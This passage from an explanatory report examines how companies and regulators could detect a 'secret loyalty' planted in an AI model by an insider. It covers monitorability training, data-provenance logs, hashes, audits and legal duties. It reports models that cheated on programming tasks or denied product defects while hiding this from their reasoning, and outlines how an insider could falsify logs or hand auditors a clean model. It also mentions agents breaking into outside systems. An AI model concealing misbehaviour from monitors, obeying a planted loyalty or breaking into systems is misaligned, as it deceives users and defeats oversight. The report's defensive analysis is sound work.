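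Anwar and colleagues tried this training on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to write shorter reasoning. The training recovered 56% of the resulting loss in monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. The original loss was slight, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale.

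The other two tests more closely resemble the case of a model keeping a secret. In one, a small model cheated on programming tasks and didn't mention this in its reasoning. In the other, a customer-service model denied product defects and had become less open about it in its reasoning.

| | Misbehaviour, before → after | Share a monitor caught, before → after | Undetected cases per 1,000, before → after |
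|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% | 851 → 167 |
| Customer service | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% | 336 → 17 |

These are large improvements, and the programming monitor's false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers removed the limit on changes to the output, the monitor caught more cheating but wrongly flagged a fifth of the honest programs.

A model's reasoning can become easier to monitor in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model still misbehaves, but its reasoning now shows it. In replacement, both its reasoning and its behaviour change. The programming model improved mostly by replacement, since it began to write reasoning that led to correct code. That is good for users, but if a loyalty were replaced this way, the company might never learn that an insider had put it there.

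The method might also fail to make a model's reasoning reveal a loyalty. If the model recommends the brother's firm every time it gets a certain request, the reasoning can't reduce any uncertainty about the choice, so the method has nothing to reward. If the model does vary its choice, reasoning that praises the firm's price predicts the recommendation without mentioning the brother. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, makes the general point that this kind of information is necessary for monitoring the reasoning but not sufficient. None of the three repaired models had a secret loyalty, and the researchers say it is not yet established whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

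Whether an insider's model would go through this training depends on when he acts and how much of the process he controls. Bakker and Anwar (2026), summarizing their paper *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose adding it as a stage after a model's main training. If every model at a company had to go through that stage, an engineer who had tampered with earlier data couldn't easily exempt his model. He could still install the loyalty in a later update, and Anwar and colleagues haven't tested whether the gains survive later training. An executive could skip the stage. To audit a suspect model, the company could also run this training on a copy and compare the copy's reasoning and answers with the original's. Nobody has reported trying this on a model with a planted loyalty.

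### Records that an insider would have to falsify

A log of which graders had access to a model's reasoning during training lets a company tell whether training might have made that reasoning look clean, which it can't tell from the finished model alone. Google could connect its model's silence about hacking to an accidental penalty because it knew which run had exposed the reasoning to the grader and which hadn't. A useful log would cover every training run, including small ones, and record both what each grader received and what its designers intended it to receive.

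Even a clean log can't rule out the spillover that Schulz describes. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also reports it, and offers two countermeasures that improved the results. So an investigator would also want to know what each grader rewarded. A reward for denying favouritism towards a politician would be suspicious even if the grader never saw the reasoning.

Records of the data matter just as much, since Lamerton and Roger's poisoned examples were far easier to find than the loyalty they produced. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping unalterable logs of where and when each piece of pretraining text was obtained, which model generated each synthetic example, and every filter and change applied to the data. The company would also test its filters by planting examples it knows to be malicious and checking that the filters catch them.

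*AI Integrity* proposes checking the finished model by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the model that users reach differs from the hash of the model the company approved, someone has swapped or modified the model. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

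Each of these records prevents only some kinds of tampering. An unalterable log prevents later changes to an entry, but it doesn't stop someone from entering false information in the first place. An engineer who adds poisoned examples could record them as the output of a trusted model. If he knows which malicious examples the company has planted, he can make sure the filters still catch those. And if the loyalty was already in the model when the company approved it, every hash will match. Automatic logs are harder to falsify than forms that staff fill in, because the engineer would have to change the software that writes them, and a colleague might notice.

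A company's own auditors could check whether an executive had overridden these controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers giving them access to staff interviews, logs, monitoring systems and code, and having them work continuously or at set intervals. They could be employees, outside specialists or both. Employees know the systems best, but a chief executive who wants a loyal model may decide their budget and read their findings first.

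### Outside access and legal duties

People outside the company can't check its records without access, and so far much of what they learn depends on what developers choose to tell them. OpenAI has promised to report the results of its monitorability evaluations for future leading models, and has added results for several older ones. But the promise holds only while such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, so it could lapse just when the reasoning becomes uninformative. Davies and Bearman want developers to give third parties access to the reasoning and to publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it. They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports all four.

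In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report from May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues likewise recommend that developers track and report changes that make their models harder to oversee. They interviewed 25 experts from companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, and reviewed the research on five sources of evidence, including behaviour, written reasoning and activations. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. If several of these sources become less reliable at the same time, an auditor can't count on one to make up for another.

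Access may not be enough if the company controls what the auditors publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they worried that the findings could reveal trade secrets. That concern is reasonable, since a competitor could learn a great deal about how a company trains its models from a log of its rewards, but an executive with a loyal model could give the same reason for suppressing a report.

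This is one of the better arguments for a legal duty. A law could require companies to keep training records for several years and show them to a regulator in confidence, which would protect trade secrets without letting executives refuse. It could also make destroying the records an offence. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that someone deleted a log, which is much easier than proving that the person meant a model to favour a politician. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a broader case for restraint after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. They argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinise.

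A duty to disclose monitorability is easier to defend than a legal minimum for it. A developer that must reach a certain score has a reason to train for it, and its model's reasoning might then suit the test but leave out whatever the test doesn't cover. A required report without a pass mark creates less pressure to do this, although a bad figure would still embarrass the company. Neither rule would reliably expose a secret loyalty, because a model can stop mentioning one politician in its reasoning without any change in its general score. To find a secret loyalty, the regulator would need the underlying records or a version of the model to test.

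An insider could tamper with that version too, by handing over a clean model while the public uses a loyal one. The regulator can guard against this by comparing the two models' hashes, if it can also check the servers the public uses, or by running some of its tests through ordinary customer accounts. The name-swap test works well through such accounts because it needs no permission from the company, and the insider can't alter the results once the auditor has them.
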